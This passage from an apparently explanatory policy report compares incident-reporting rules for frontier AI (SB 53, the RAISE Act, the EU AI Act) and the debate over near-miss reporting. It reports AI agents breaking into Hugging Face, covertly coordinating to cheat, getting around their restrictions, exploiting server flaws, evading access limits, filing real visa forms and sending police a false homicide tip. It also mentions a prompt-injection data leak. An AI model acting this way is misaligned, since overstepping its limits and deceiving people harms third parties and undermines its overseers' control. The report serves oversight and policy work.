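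The OECD's line depends on harm, and the American line depends on whether the operator's controls held. Here is how four events might be classified, though the third is debatable:

| Event | OECD | US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Control incident |
| An OpenAI agent gets around its restrictions and questions a public chatbot, with no known harm | Hazard | Control incident |
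| Permissions block a coding agent that tries to delete another team's database | Hazard | Control near miss |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads them leaks customer data | Incident | Cybersecurity incident |

The second event is a near miss in the ordinary engineering sense. A rule requiring companies to report control incidents would therefore cover many near misses, even if it never used the term "near miss". The last event is not a control incident because somebody told the agent to do it.

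### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in nearly the same way:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury.
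- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Broadly, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

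The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 does.

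| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | No |
| Internal use | Yes, if the event is serious enough | Yes, if the event is serious enough | Unclear for unreleased models |
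| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how high the American reporting thresholds are. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. This is unsurprising given the definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause might apply because the agents secretly coordinated to cheat, but only if this increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers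 routinely share what they learn.

If near misses had to be reported, the length of the deadline would matter. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents moving through its research network. A report due within 72 hours would have reached the authorities by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as 12 July, the day after the break-in began. A team saw internet access in late May, and either deadline would have required a report of that before the break-in. But the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, so they might well have decided that there was nothing to report.

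New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer with poor monitoring could therefore miss incidents and comply with the law for years without filing a report.

### What developers report voluntarily

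Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes events that none of these laws clearly required the company to report. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which the company notified.

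Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, but Anthropic could have prevented the August applications if it had noticed those in May.

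In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as claiming to have seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

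The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". About ten weeks of the 81 days between the tip and the notification passed before Anthropic detected it, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would have removed only a week or so of the delay. Better monitoring could have removed most of it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

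Sharing material with outsiders can also expose gaps in a company's own search. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, an evaluation nonprofit.

The White House responded to Anthropic's October report by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, its AI task force then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA followed on 16 October. The last three of its ten voluntary practices concern reporting, and cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for reporting near misses to the three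 agencies, and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and look for root causes.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes what it calls the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments. The guidance recommends outside auditors and warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. However, it leaves a common severity scale to future work, so recipients of near-miss reports have no agreed way to compare the severity of near misses at different companies. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

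Developers also have a private channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety risks, but exactly how the companies use it is unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have used it to share a warning like United's.

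### The argument over wider duties

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify the data that developers must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to tell which agent took an action. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they did, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbour arrangements, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes from the Hugging Face case that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

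The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues for a narrower reporting duty. It wants reportable events to be clearly defined, and says voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and precursors because not every anomaly or false positive merits a formal report.

The volume of reports could be large. The hypothetical coding agent described earlier may make 20 attempts a week to change something outside its task, or about 1,000 a year. If a hundred companies each ran one such agent and reported every attempt, they would send about 100,000 reports a year, roughly as many as ASRS receives. NASA copes with that number, but a regulator could also require reports only for attempts above a minimum conditional loss probability. An attempt that the agent's permissions blocked scored 6 in 10,000, while an attempt in a session with overly wide access scored 6 in 100. With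 a cut-off of 1 in 100, each company would report about ten attempts a year. But without a shared model for calculating these scores, a company could report less by choosing optimistic assumptions.

Vague triggers create a similar problem, because two honest companies could easily disagree about whether an event carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. A regulator could instead require a report whenever an event contradicts a containment claim in the developer's safety case. That would give developers a reason to make fewer or weaker claims, so the regulator would have to specify the most important claims itself.

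Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that someone suing or prosecuting a company could use a candid report of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

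Aviation reduced this problem with anonymity as well as immunity. Anonymity is harder in AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report of an unreleased model breaking out of a hacking test would probably identify its developer even without a name, so a safe harbour for AI would have to rely more on legal protection. It could borrow the ASRS conditions by excluding deliberate violations and requiring a report within days. Even then, it would be a bigger concession than a pilot receives, since it might cover a whole company's decisions about how much to spend on safety.

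An alternative is to accept confidential reports from individual engineers, as ASRS does from pilots. SB 53 already protects employees who report AI safety violations, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. A neutral recipient could also take reports of events that broke no rule, such as an alert that a colleague dismissed. Engineers usually sign confidentiality agreements, so a law would probably have to allow these reports explicitly.

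Some details should stay private for a while. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. A regulator could receive the full account immediately and publish it after the affected organisations had fixed the flaws, much as NASA sends out alerts without the reporters' names.

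None of this covers models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang note that developers of such models have difficulty observing incidents, because other people run the models on their own computers. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to companies that deploy models and agents, since those companies may have the only record of what happened.
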